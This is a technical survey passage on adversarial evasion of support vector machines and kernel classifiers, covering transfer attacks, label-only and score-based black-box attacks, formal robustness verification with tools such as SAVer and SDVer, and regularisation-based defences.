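Attacks built with the same Gaussian surrogates also worked against an RBF network, a neural network with a layer of Gaussian units (this one had 600). They fooled it in 61.3% to 69.1% of cases, not far below the 74.1% that the gradient-quotient attack achieved with full access to the network.

Han and Rubinstein report transfer rates of 54% to 71% between linear SVMs, compared with roughly 40% in the experiments of Papernot and colleagues. The difference is probably due to how far each attack moved its inputs. Papernot and colleagues took one step, of a size chosen so that the surrogate misclassified nearly every image, while Han and Rubinstein kept modifying each input after the surrogate had misclassified it.

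Papernot and colleagues also tested transfer between different types of classifier. When they used a logistic regression to prepare images, changing each pixel by up to 0.25, the linear SVM misclassified 91.4% of them and a decision tree 87.4%. Depending on the classifier used to prepare the images, error rates ranged from 47% to 89% for the decision tree, the easiest target overall, and from 0.8% to 38% for the neural network, the hardest. A vote among five different classifiers still misclassified 44% of the images prepared on the logistic regression.

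Comparing these results with the table above shows that a surrogate's agreement with its target is a poor guide to whether attacks transfer. The surrogates copied the neural network well and the decision tree worst, but the neural network was the most resistant to attack and the decision tree was the most easily fooled. One reason is that agreement on ordinary images is weak evidence of how far those images are from the boundary.

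Some errors on transferred images may be due to the size of the change. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) checks for this by comparing transferred images with images altered by random noise. It uses 50 linear SVMs and 50 neural networks, each trained on 10,000 random MNIST digits. Images prepared on the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than noise did, but images prepared on the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. A linear SVM is therefore a much better surrogate for another SVM than for a network.

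### What makes an attack transfer

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer by treating the target's decision function as a straight slope near the input. If the attacker makes an ℓ2 change of size ε directly against the surrogate's gradient, the target's score for a malicious input falls by about

ε × ‖∇g(x)‖ × cos θ,

where ∇g(x) is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with full access has θ = 0. The length of the surrogate's gradient drops out, so only its direction matters.

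Suppose the target's gradient is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1), which has a length of 0.86, and the surrogate's is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The surrogate's gradient has the wrong sign for the second feature, but the cosine between the two gradients is still 0.74. With a budget of 0.1, the transferred change lowers the target's score by 0.064, compared with 0.086 for an attacker with full access.

The length of the target's gradient affects every attacker, whichever surrogate they use, and stronger regularization generally reduces it. The cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, depends on both models.

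They add a factor that is not in the formula, the variability of the surrogate's loss. To measure it, they train the surrogate on several samples of data from the same source and take the variance of its loss at a given input. A surrogate that fits its training set very closely has dips in its decision function that a different sample would not produce. An attack can end up in one of these dips, which the target probably doesn't have.

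Gradient lengths and variances are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. In the experiments, a weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable classifier. The alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients can be compared across algorithms. An attacker can't compute it without the target's gradient, but a designer can use it to predict, without running any attacks, which surrogates would be dangerous.

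### Strongly and weakly regularized SVMs

Demontis and colleagues tested their explanation on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on another 5,900, and limited the attacks to ℓ2 budgets of up to 5. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularized version of each type of model. For the SVMs, strong regularization meant C = 0.01 with the linear kernel and C = 1 with the Gaussian kernel, and weak regularization meant C = 100 with either kernel. Both Gaussian SVMs used γ = 0.01.

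For both kernels, the SVM with the smaller C was harder to evade with full access and also made the better surrogate. Significance tests comparing the two versions over ten random splits of the data give p-values below 0.01, which is only possible if the difference has the same direction in all ten splits. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data transferred about as well. However, adversarial examples from strongly regularized surrogates needed larger changes, because weakly regularized surrogates have more dips close to the original input.

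The results were similar on Drebin, a collection of Android apps, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app. SVMs with a smaller C were again better surrogates and were harder to evade.

None of this tests narrow kernels. Han and Rubinstein had found that plain gradient descent nearly always works with γ = 0.01 on MNIST, so the linear approximation is most accurate in that setting. The worked example shows how it can fail. At (1.1, 0), the gradients of the SVMs with γ = 0.5 and γ = 5 point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1 and the formula predicts that an attack on the first will be counterproductive against the second. This is true for the first small step, but the attack continues to (−0.1, 0), which both SVMs misclassify. Poor alignment at the starting point therefore does not prove that a narrow-kernel target is safe.

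Two later studies of neural networks complicate the advice to use a smooth, stable surrogate. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares ordinary surrogates with surrogates trained to withstand attacks. The robust surrogates did 35 percentage points worse on average against an ordinary target, but 6 points better against robust targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and finds no consistent link between robustness and how well attacks on them transfer. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across nine attacks, so the link may be positive for some attacks and negative for others. Both results fit alignment better than a general advantage for robust surrogates. Neither study tests whether robust kernel machines make good surrogates.

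### An SVM as surrogate for a random forest

A surrogate can also help an attacker who has full access to the target. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which compares features with fixed thresholds. The forest's score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Russu replaces the true labels in the forest's training data with the forest's predictions and trains an SVM on the relabeled data. The attack then follows the SVM's gradient, and the forest's output determines whether it has succeeded.

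Russu only illustrates the method on data with two features, but experiments by Demontis and colleagues suggest that it can work on a larger scale. On the digits, small changes prepared on most of their other models, including SVMs, fooled random forests. One tree classified a digit as 8 or 9 based on whether a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, too small a change to notice, and the tree's classification changed. An ℓ2 attack alters nearly every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. On the Android apps, where the attack could change only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

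### Following the boundary with labels alone

A label-only attack can start from any input that the target puts in the desired class and repeatedly bisect the line segment between that input and the original. In the worked example with γ = 5, ten queries locate the boundary between (1.1, 0) and (−1, 0) to within about 0.002.

The crossing point is usually not the boundary point nearest the original input, so the attacker then moves along the boundary to find a closer one. Methods differ in how they choose the next direction. Acharya and colleagues describe SurFree, which treats the boundary as a hyperplane and uses geometry to estimate where a closer point lies. This assumption is exact for a linear SVM and reasonable for a Gaussian SVM over short distances, unless the kernel is narrow. RayS, designed for ℓ∞ budgets, searches a discrete set of directions for the one in which the boundary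 is nearest.

Tabular data need a different procedure because a point halfway between two categories may not exist. The attack in *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) makes random valid changes of increasing size until the label flips, concentrating on the features that contribute most to the prediction. It halves the gap between the last unsuccessful record and the first successful one, then moves one feature at a time back towards its original value, keeping each change that leaves the label wrong. The attacker limits this last stage to K queries per feature. With 57 features, as in the Spambase emails, and K = 10, the limit is 570 queries per record. The paper reports success rates above 90% on targets ranging from classical classifiers to systems built on language models. It measures the changes with a distance weighted by each feature's contribution, so their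 sizes are not comparable with ordinary ℓ2 budgets.

These queries produce only one adversarial example, whereas a surrogate can be reused. But a label-only attack works on the real boundary and doesn't depend on transfer. Acharya and colleagues compared the two approaches in November 2026 on small scanned images of blank and filled-in bubbles. Their eight targets include a linear SVM but no kernel SVM. Against one target, a large transformer, two label-only attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 reduced robust accuracy to 49.4% and 49.8%. A transfer attack with the same budget left it at 100%, even though its surrogate had learned from the target's answers. With only two classes, a figure near 50% may mean that the attacks flipped nearly all images of one class and hardly any of the other.

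### Searching with scores

Access to scores rather than labels alone made no difference in that comparison. The Square attack, which uses the target's probabilities, left a robust accuracy of 50.0%. It repaints randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps a change only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the closest competing class. The squares become smaller as the attack goes on.

Scores can even mislead an attacker against a narrow-kernel SVM. Suppose an attacker at (1.1, 0) in the example with γ = 5 tries a step of 0.3 in each direction and keeps the one with the lowest score. A step to the left gives 0.819 and a step to the right gives 0.449, so the attacker goes right, away from the boundary, as gradient descent does. An attacker who sees only labels and starts from the other side of the boundary doesn't have this problem. Accepting some steps that don't lower the score the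 most also helps, because the step to the left still lowers it and leads to the boundary.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. It makes many random variants of an input, scores them, and uses the better ones to produce the next generation. It needs no gradient and can work directly on files, which matters for malware. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) points out that a gradient attack on a PDF detector produces a list of feature values, and there may be no working file that has them.

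The best-known targets of such searches are two PDF malware detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. Hidost describes a file by the paths in its internal tree structure. One version uses a Gaussian SVM and the other uses a decision tree. On unaltered files, both versions were 99.8% accurate and had a false-alarm rate below 0.06%. Xu and colleagues nevertheless evaded PDFrate and Hidost with an evolutionary search guided by the detectors' scores.

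Attackers can still search for evasive files when the detector hides its scores. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) presents EvadeHC, a method for attackers who see only whether the detector accepts or rejects a file, and tests it on the same two detectors. It also tests stricter versions of the detectors, which use a lower score threshold for flagging files (below 0 for Hidost). With a stricter threshold, the search has to go further, but the detector also flags more legitimate files.

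## Distance to the decision boundary and proofs of robustness

Proving that an input has no adversarial example nearby requires analyzing the decision function itself, because attacks can fail even when such an example exists. For a linear SVM, the exact distance from the input to the decision boundary is easy to compute. For a kernel SVM, quick estimates of this distance can be too high or too low, and proofs usually guarantee a distance smaller than the true one.

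### Margins in kernel feature space

The same margin in kernel feature space can correspond to very different distances in input space. For example, a Gaussian SVM trained on only two examples, one malicious and one legitimate, has its boundary halfway between them. Its margin is therefore half their distance in feature space, or √(2 − 2k)/2, where k is their similarity. With γ = 500, k is practically zero and the margin is 0.71 whether the examples are 0.2 or 20 apart in input space. The boundary is 0.1 from each example in the first case and 10 in the second.

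The narrower the kernel, the less an attacker has to change an input x to move φ(x) a given distance in feature space. To move φ(x) by a distance of 1, the attacker has to change x by 2.6 if γ = 0.1, but only by 0.083 if γ = 100. With a narrow kernel, even a wide margin in feature space therefore guarantees robustness only to small changes in the input. The boundary may still be far from the input, because the shortest path to it in feature space usually passes through points that don't correspond to any input.

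### The exact distance for a linear SVM

If g(x) = w·x + b, a change δ reaches the boundary when w·δ = −g(x). In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest such change is parallel to w and has length |g(x)|/‖w‖. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is |g(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and in the ℓ1 norm it is |g(x)| divided by the largest absolute weight. For example, with w = (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) and a score of 0.5, the distance is 0.58 in the ℓ2 norm, 0.42 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.63 in the ℓ1 norm.

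Limits on the features can increase these distances. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives fast algorithms for finding the smallest change when every feature must stay between 0 and 1. For the ℓ2 norm, the solution still follows w, except that each feature stops when it reaches its limit and the others change more to compensate. If all three features in the example start at 0.5, the unrestricted solution would lower the first by 0.54, taking it below 0. The smallest permitted change is (−0.5, 0.3, −0.1), with a length of 0.59.

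### The first-order estimate for a kernel SVM

A kernel SVM has no single weight vector in input space, but one can treat g as linear near the input and use its gradient instead, which gives an estimated distance of |g(x)|/‖∇g(x)‖. This estimate can be checked on the worked example with support vectors at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The boundary there is the vertical line through the origin at every γ, so the true distance is the absolute value of the horizontal coordinate.

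| γ | Input | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.2, 0) | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0) | 1.42 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | (1.1, 0) | 6.70 | 1.1 |
| 5 | (1.1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 5 | (1.4, 0) | 0.25 | 1.4 |

The estimate is good close to the boundary, where g is nearly linear. At (1.1, 0) with γ = 0.5, the input is near the top of the malicious support vector's bump, where the slope is gentle, and the estimate is six times too large. At (1.4, 0) with γ = 5, the input is on the steep outer side of a narrow bump. The estimate assumes that the steep slope continues down to zero, but g levels off before reaching zero. The estimate of 1.00 at (1.1, 0) with γ = 5 is close to the true distance only by coincidence, because the gradient there leads away from the boundary.

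Hein and Andriushchenko therefore use the first-order solution only as a direction. A binary search finds the drop in the straight-line model's score that puts the changed input exactly on the boundary. At (1.1, 0) with γ = 0.5, a drop of 0.145 instead of the full 0.885 moves the input by 1.1. The resulting distance is an upper limit on the smallest change that reaches the boundary. With γ = 5 the search would fail, because no step in that direction reaches the boundary.

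### A guaranteed distance for the Gaussian kernel

A lower limit requires an argument that covers every possible change. In feature space, g is linear, so the scores of two inputs x and x′ differ by w·(φ(x) − φ(x′)). This can't exceed the length of w times the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′), so

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

The length of w follows from the support vectors, since ‖w‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). To change the label, the score has to change by at least |g(x)|. That is possible only if k(x, x′) is at most 1 − g(x)²/(2‖w‖²). For a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γr²), where r is the ℓ2 size of the change. Solving for r gives

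r ≥ √(−ln(1 − g(x)²/(2‖w‖²)) / γ).

No change smaller than this bound can alter the label. If g(x)² is at least 2‖w‖², no change of any size can alter it, but this happens only if the offset b is large. After computing ‖w‖ once, one can certify each new input from its score g(x) alone.

At (1.1, 0), the formula gives a certified distance of 0.72 for γ = 0.5 but only 0.23 for γ = 5, although the true distance is 1.1 in both cases. The input's distance from the boundary in feature space, |g(x)|/‖w‖, is also the same, at 0.67, so the difference comes only from the conversion to input space. Without an offset, |g(x)| can't exceed ‖w‖, so the certified distance is at most √(ln 2/γ), or 1.18σ.

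The formula is also a poor way to compare kernels. The same derivation for the Laplacian kernel gives r ≥ −σ ln(1 − g(x)²/(2‖w‖²)). With σ = 1 and a feature-space distance of 0.67, the certified radius is 0.26, compared with 0.72 for the Gaussian kernel, because the Laplacian kernel's sharp peak lets a tiny change in x move φ(x) a long way. Yet the Laplacian SVM that Yadav and colleagues attacked on FashionMNIST withstood PGD better than the Gaussian one, so a small certificate may only mean that the proof is weak.

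### Bounds based on the steepest slope

Hein and Andriushchenko prove a guarantee that looks only at the neighbourhood of the input. Let G(R) be the length of the steepest gradient anywhere within a distance R of x. Within that distance, g can't fall by more than G(R) per unit moved, so the label can't change within

min(R, |g(x)|/G(R)).

This holds for any R, so one can search for the R that gives the largest guarantee. For more than two classes, the theorem uses the difference between the predicted class's score and the score of every other class. It also covers other norms, and for linear classifiers it gives the exact distance because the gradient is the same everywhere. In the worked example, it certifies 0.80 for γ = 0.5 and 0.50 for γ = 5.

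Those figures assume that one knows G(R) exactly, which is realistic only for a toy problem. For a Gaussian kernel, Hein and Andriushchenko write the squared length of the gradient as a sum over all pairs of training examples and maximize each pair's term separately. The terms reach their maxima at different points, so the total overestimates the squared length. This bound reduces the guarantee in the example to 0.64 for γ = 0.5, which is less than the simpler formula certifies, and to 0.26 for γ = 5. With 60,000 training examples there are 3.6 billion ordered pairs, and the computation was so slow that they evaluated the guarantee only for their best settings.

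Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments on handwritten digits used kernel logistic regression, whose decision function has the same form as an SVM's. The guarantees for these models were weaker than those for neural networks with one hidden layer, which they attribute mainly to the looseness of the bound. Their illustrations of attacked digits support this explanation. In most of them, the images that the kernel models misclassified had been changed so much that the new label made sense, while those that the networks misclassified still clearly showed the original digit. The kernel models were therefore probably more robust than the networks, despite their weaker guarantees.

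A cruder approach uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. In the networks they tested, Hein and Andriushchenko found that using the steepest slope near the input instead certified distances up to eight times as large. But the global constant is easier to control during training. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) prove in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* that limiting this constant provides a certificate of robustness, and they develop ways to limit it for kernel classifiers.

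### Proofs with intervals

Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, used abstract interpretation, a method from software verification. Their verifier, SAVer, evaluates g on a whole set of inputs at once and obtains a range that must contain every possible score. If the range lies entirely above or below zero, all the inputs in the set get the same label. If it includes zero, the result is undecided.

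The simplest way to represent the set is to give each feature an interval. Take the input (1.1, 0) in the example with γ = 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The first feature ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 and the second from −0.5 to 0.5. The calculation then proceeds as follows:

1. The squared distance to the malicious support vector is between 0 and 0.61, so the similarity to it is between 0.74 and 1.
2. The squared distance to the legitimate support vector is between 2.56 and 7.01, so the similarity to it is between 0.03 and 0.28.
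3. The score is at least 0.74 − 0.28 = 0.46 and at most 1 − 0.03 = 0.97.

The score is always positive, so no change within the budget can evade the SVM. With a budget of 1, the same steps give a range from −0.21 to 1.00, which doesn't prove robustness. The input is still safe, because the attacker can't move it past 0.1 on the horizontal axis, and the lowest possible score is 0.07. The calculated minimum is too low because it combines the malicious support vector's similarity to an input at (2.1, 1) with the legitimate one's similarity to an input at (0.1, 0), and no input can be at both points.

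Intervals do surprisingly well in this example, proving robustness up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.84. This also covers every ℓ2 change of that size, since no single feature can change by more than the ℓ2 norm of the whole change.

| Method | Certified ℓ2 distance, γ = 0.5 | Certified ℓ2 distance, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-kernel formula | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Steepest slope, bounded pair by pair | 0.64 | 0.26 |
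| Steepest slope, exact | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Intervals | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| True distance | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With only two equally weighted support vectors, the interval proof depends on which one is closer, whatever the width of the kernel. Real SVMs have many support vectors and features, and a narrow kernel makes the proof harder. If the pixel differences between an image and a support vector add up to 100, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lets their squared distance vary over a range of about 12. The highest possible similarity is then 1.8 times the lowest with γ = 0.05, but about 400 times the lowest with the narrower kernel at γ = 0.5. Summing such wide ranges over thousands of support vectors makes it hard to exclude zero from the interval for the decision function.

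### Reduced affine forms

Intervals lose track of the fact that several parts of a formula depend on the same feature. If x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −2 to 2 instead of zero. SAVer therefore also uses reduced affine forms, which record how each intermediate result depends on each feature:

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ + aᵣεᵣ.

Each ε stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. The symbols ε₁ to εₙ represent the attacker's changes to the n features, so equal contributions cancel in subtraction. Squares and exponentials can't be written exactly in this form, so SAVer approximates each with a straight line and adds the largest possible error to the last term. Ordinary affine forms would add a new symbol for every such operation, which means at least one for every support vector. Collecting all the errors in a single term keeps the calculation manageable but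 prevents them from cancelling later.

Ranzato and Zanella show the benefit of reduced affine forms on a polynomial SVM with four support vectors. For all inputs within an ℓ∞ distance of 1 from the point (5, 1), intervals put the score between −9.2 and 12.7, whereas reduced affine forms put it between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the classification doesn't change. But in the Gaussian example with a budget of 1, affine forms give a range of about −0.55 to 1.41, which is wider than the range from intervals. Since neither method is always better, SAVer runs both and keeps the overlap of the two ranges.

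The calculation also has to allow for the computer's rounding errors. SAVer rounds the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, so a rounding error can't turn an undecided case into a false proof.

### Kernels and votes

For a linear SVM, SAVer combines the support vectors into the weight vector w. Each feature then appears only once in the formula, so the intervals are exact. If the score's range includes zero, an adversarial example exists, and one can construct it by moving each feature to whichever end of its interval lowers the score. For a polynomial kernel, SAVer bounds the inner product and then multiplies the result by itself the required number of times. For a Gaussian kernel, it bounds the squared distance and then the exponential.

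For a ten-class SVM that uses the one-vs-one scheme, SAVer examines each pair of classes and either proves which class wins throughout the permitted region or leaves the pair undecided. It then computes the minimum and maximum number of votes each class could receive. A proven win adds one vote to both totals for the winning class, while an undecided pair adds one vote only to the maximum for each of its two classes. The SVM is provably robust at that input if the predicted class's minimum exceeds every other class's maximum.

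Suppose there are three classes, and class 3 provably beats the other two, but the contest between classes 1 and 2 is undecided. Class 3 has two votes and the others have at most one each, which proves the prediction. If the contest between classes 2 and 3 is also undecided, class 3 may have only one vote and class 2 may have two, so the proof fails.

This counting can fail even when every pairwise answer is as precise as possible. Ranzato and Zanella construct a case with five classes in which class 1 wins with three votes at each of two inputs. Class 5 gets two votes at each input, but against different opponents. These add up to four possible votes for class 5, so the count can't rule it out as the winner. The results for linear SVMs with several classes are therefore no longer exact, although each pairwise result is.

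### What SAVer proved

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using the images that each SVM classified correctly. Of the linear, polynomial and Gaussian SVMs they trained on MNIST, the Gaussian one had the highest share of provably robust images. SAVer took a few milliseconds per image with intervals. With reduced affine forms, it took at most half a second and usually proved more images robust.

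They also compared SAVer with DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, on the first 100 MNIST test images. The table shows the share of images for which each verifier proved robustness. One of the networks had undergone adversarial training.

| ℓ∞ budget | Gaussian SVM | Polynomial SVM, degree 9 | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
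| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.015 | 100% | 98.9% | 97% | 75% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 97.8% | 92% | 25% |
| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

The Gaussian SVM's result is strong, since a budget of 0.030 is almost the 8/255 commonly used today. However, the sample is small. The polynomial SVM's last figure reflects only about three images without a proof of robustness, and a perfect score on 100 images is compatible with a true rate of about 97%.

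The comparison with networks is weaker evidence of which classifier is more robust. The 10% for the ordinary network is a lower limit because the remaining images may be vulnerable, or the network may be robust on them in ways DeepPoly could not prove. Ranzato and Zanella also had to read the network percentages off published charts.

The same caution applies to Ranzato and Zanella's other comparisons. SVMs trained on more data were provably robust on a smaller share of images, which they attribute to overfitting. But more data usually also means more support vectors, each of which adds some approximation error, so the proofs may have become weaker even if the SVMs were no less robust. The share was also lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, and Ranzato and Zanella say only that robustness is "probably" harder both to achieve and to prove on Fashion-MNIST.

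In a further test, the attacker could change the pixels in a frame around the edge of the image in any way. Proofs of robustness were much more common for MNIST, where the digits are in the middle, than for Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes often extend to the border.

### Later verifiers

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) found that the large majority of verification methods were for trained neural networks rather than SVMs. The main later attempt to improve on SAVer's precision is SDVer, which was designed for two-class SVMs and presented in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023).

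SDVer writes the SVM as a small neural network. For a Gaussian kernel, the first layer subtracts every support vector from the input and squares the differences, the second adds them up and takes the exponentials, and the output is their weighted sum. SDVer then bounds the lowest score in the permitted region. Finding this score exactly is generally intractable because the values in all the layers must come from the same input. SDVer instead allows mismatches between layers but adds a penalty for each one. For any choice of penalties, the problem splits into many small ones that are easy to solve, and their total is never higher than the true lowest score. SDVer adjusts the penalties to raise this total and proves robustness once the total is above zero.

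In the two-support-vector example with a budget of 1, the interval calculation failed because it used two different inputs. Penalizing the difference between them can raise the lower limit from −0.21 to about −0.14 at most, which is still negative and so doesn't prove robustness.

Liu and colleagues compared SDVer with SAVer on two pairs of digits and two pairs of clothing types, using the first 100 test images of each. For linear SVMs, the two verifiers proved the same share of images robust, as expected, since intervals are already exact there. SDVer did the same or slightly better for polynomial kernels and clearly better for Gaussian ones. At least some of the images SAVer left undecided were therefore robust, but SAVer was too imprecise to prove it. SDVer may need millions of iterations, and Liu and colleagues concede that it has no advantage in speed.

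Their results also show that accuracy doesn't predict provable robustness. The SVMs for 0 and 1, for 4 and 9, and for ankle boots and bags all classified every test image correctly, but at the same budget, the share of provably robust images was highest for 0 and 1.

Tabular data cause a different problem, because a table usually stores a category such as colour as several columns, exactly one of which is 1. If red and green are both possible, intervals also allow records that are both colours or neither. Pal, Ranzato and colleagues extend SAVer in *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines* with a representation that tracks which combinations are possible. They use it mainly to prove that an SVM gives similar people the same classification, which is mathematically the same as robustness.

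When a proof fails, they also search for a counterexample. The coefficients of the affine form indicate which features influence the score most and in which direction, so the search starts at the corner of the permitted region that seems most likely to change the label. If the label stays the same, the search halves the region along the most influential feature and repeats in both halves until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The proofs give a lower bound on the share of robust inputs, and the counterexamples give an upper bound.

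*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software that allows verifiers designed for neural networks to be used on SVMs. The software reads an SVM trained in scikit-learn and translates it, including the one-vs-one votes, into a graph of operations like those in a neural network. It can pass verification problems to nine existing tools. Alberti and colleagues also warn that a proof may not apply to the system in use. If a program rescales its inputs before classifying them and the verifier is given only the classifier, the proved budget applies to the rescaled data.

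None of these SVM verifiers was designed for the Laplacian kernel, although the interval method should work for any kernel whose similarity falls steadily with distance. Yadav and colleagues tested Laplacian kernels extensively, but they relied on attacks, so their figures are upper estimates of robustness.

### The number of features

More features help an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change all of them at once. If a linear SVM has d weights of equal size, an input's ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is its ℓ2 distance divided by √d. For a 784-pixel image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1 corresponds to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.036, or about 9 of 255 brightness steps. The difference is smaller if most of the weight is on a few pixels. A proof of robustness to ℓ2 changes of size r also covers ℓ∞ changes, but only up to r/√d.

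The number of pixels can overstate the attacker's freedom, though, which depends mainly on the number of directions in which the data vary. In most digit images, for example, the corners are black. If an attacker brightens a pixel that is black in the original image and in every support vector, all the squared distances grow by the same amount, so all the Gaussian similarities shrink by the same factor. Their weighted sum moves towards zero but keeps its sign. Changing such a pixel is therefore useless unless the offset b has the opposite sign and is large enough to outweigh the reduced sum.

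There is less theory about trained kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues cite an analysis by Hassani and Javanmard of random-feature classifiers, in which the numbers of input features, random features and training examples all grow in proportion. In that setting, too many random features reduce robustness. Yadav and colleagues mostly found the opposite in their own experiments, perhaps because real image data don't match the assumptions of the analysis. They leave it to future work to prove that individual inputs are further from the boundary in kernel machines than in neural networks.

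## Defence by regularisation, kernel choice and error costs

A designer can try to make an SVM harder to evade by changing the penalty on its weights, its kernel, or the cost of each kind of error. These changes leave training itself about as fast as before. Russu, Demontis and colleagues aimed for this in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (2016), arguing that slow training and complicated software keep designers from adopting more elaborate defences. For linear SVMs, a theorem shows which penalty suits which attack. The advice for kernel SVMs has weaker support, and researchers disagree on whether wide or narrow kernels are safer.

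### The penalty on the weights as a defence

SVM training minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of w, usually to avoid overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that the penalty has another meaning. Suppose an adversary moves each training example xᵢ by some δᵢ, and the sizes of all these changes add up to at most c. If no hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, then for every w and b

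worst total hinge loss = Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)) + c·D(w).

Here D(w) is the dual norm of w, the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size 1. The proof has two steps:

1. Moving an example by δᵢ changes its score by at most D(w)‖δᵢ‖. The hinge loss can't rise by more than the score changes, so the total loss rises by at most c·D(w).
2. Since no hyperplane separates the data, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary, where any further change in the wrong direction adds fully to the hinge loss. An adversary who spends the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by exactly c·D(w).

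An SVM that minimises the ordinary loss plus the penalty therefore also minimises the worst-case loss. The second step shows that the result would be the same if the adversary could move only one example.

The standard SVM penalizes ½‖w‖² instead of c‖w‖, but the two give the same classifier if c equals ‖w‖/C for the trained SVM. A smaller C therefore corresponds to a larger disturbance. This fits the transfer experiments on digits and Android apps, in which SVMs with a smaller C were harder to evade.

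The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because c limits the total perturbation across the whole training set. A real attacker can change every malicious input by up to ε. Covering n such changes would require c = nε, and Xu and colleagues consider a penalty that large far too conservative. Examples well beyond the margin can move some distance without adding any loss, but the penalty counts their movement anyway. Xu and colleagues aimed to explain why SVMs do well on new data, which they treat as a perturbed copy of the training data. Yadav and colleagues point out that this work includes no empirical evidence of robustness.

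### Matching the penalty to the attack

The dual norm depends on the norm used to measure the attacker's changes. For each norm, the table lists the matching penalty and the most that a change of size 1 can lower the score of each of two linear classifiers with different weights.

| Norm of the attack | Matching penalty | w = (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) | w = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sparse) | ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight | 0.8 | 0.5 |
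| ℓ2 (dense) | ℓ2, the length of w | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1, the sum of absolute weights | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A sparse attacker puts the whole budget into the feature with the largest weight, so the best defence is to keep all the weights equally small. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature at once, so it is better to have a few large weights and many near zero. Classifiers with these two weight patterns are almost equally vulnerable to an ℓ2 attack.

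Adjusting C only changes the strength of the ℓ2 penalty, whereas an ℓ∞ penalty suits sparse attacks. This may explain why C made no difference when Biggio and colleagues used a sparse attack on linear PDF malware detectors in 2013.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested SVMs with different penalties. An SVM with an ℓ∞ penalty is easy to train by linear programming, but nearly all its feature weights are non-zero, which takes memory and processing time on a phone or embedded device. They therefore proposed an "octagonal" penalty, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞. The ℓ1 term sets many weights to zero, the ℓ∞ term evens out the rest, and ρ controls the balance between them.

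### Digits, spam and PDF files

Russu shows the effect on a single handwritten "9", altered to make the classifier label it an "8". The sparse attack could change the image by up to 2,000 grey levels in total, and the dense attack had an ℓ2 budget of 250 grey levels. A negative score means the attack succeeded.

| Penalty | Score after sparse attack | Score after dense attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (standard SVM) | −0.19 | 0.24 |
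| ℓ∞ | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| ℓ1 | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 (elastic net) | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ (octagonal) | 0.032 | −0.11 |

Only the signs can be compared across SVMs, because each SVM has its own scale. The signs agree with the theory. SVMs with an ℓ∞ component withstood the sparse attack, and those with an ℓ2 component withstood the dense attack. The ℓ1 penalty, which suits neither attack, failed against both.

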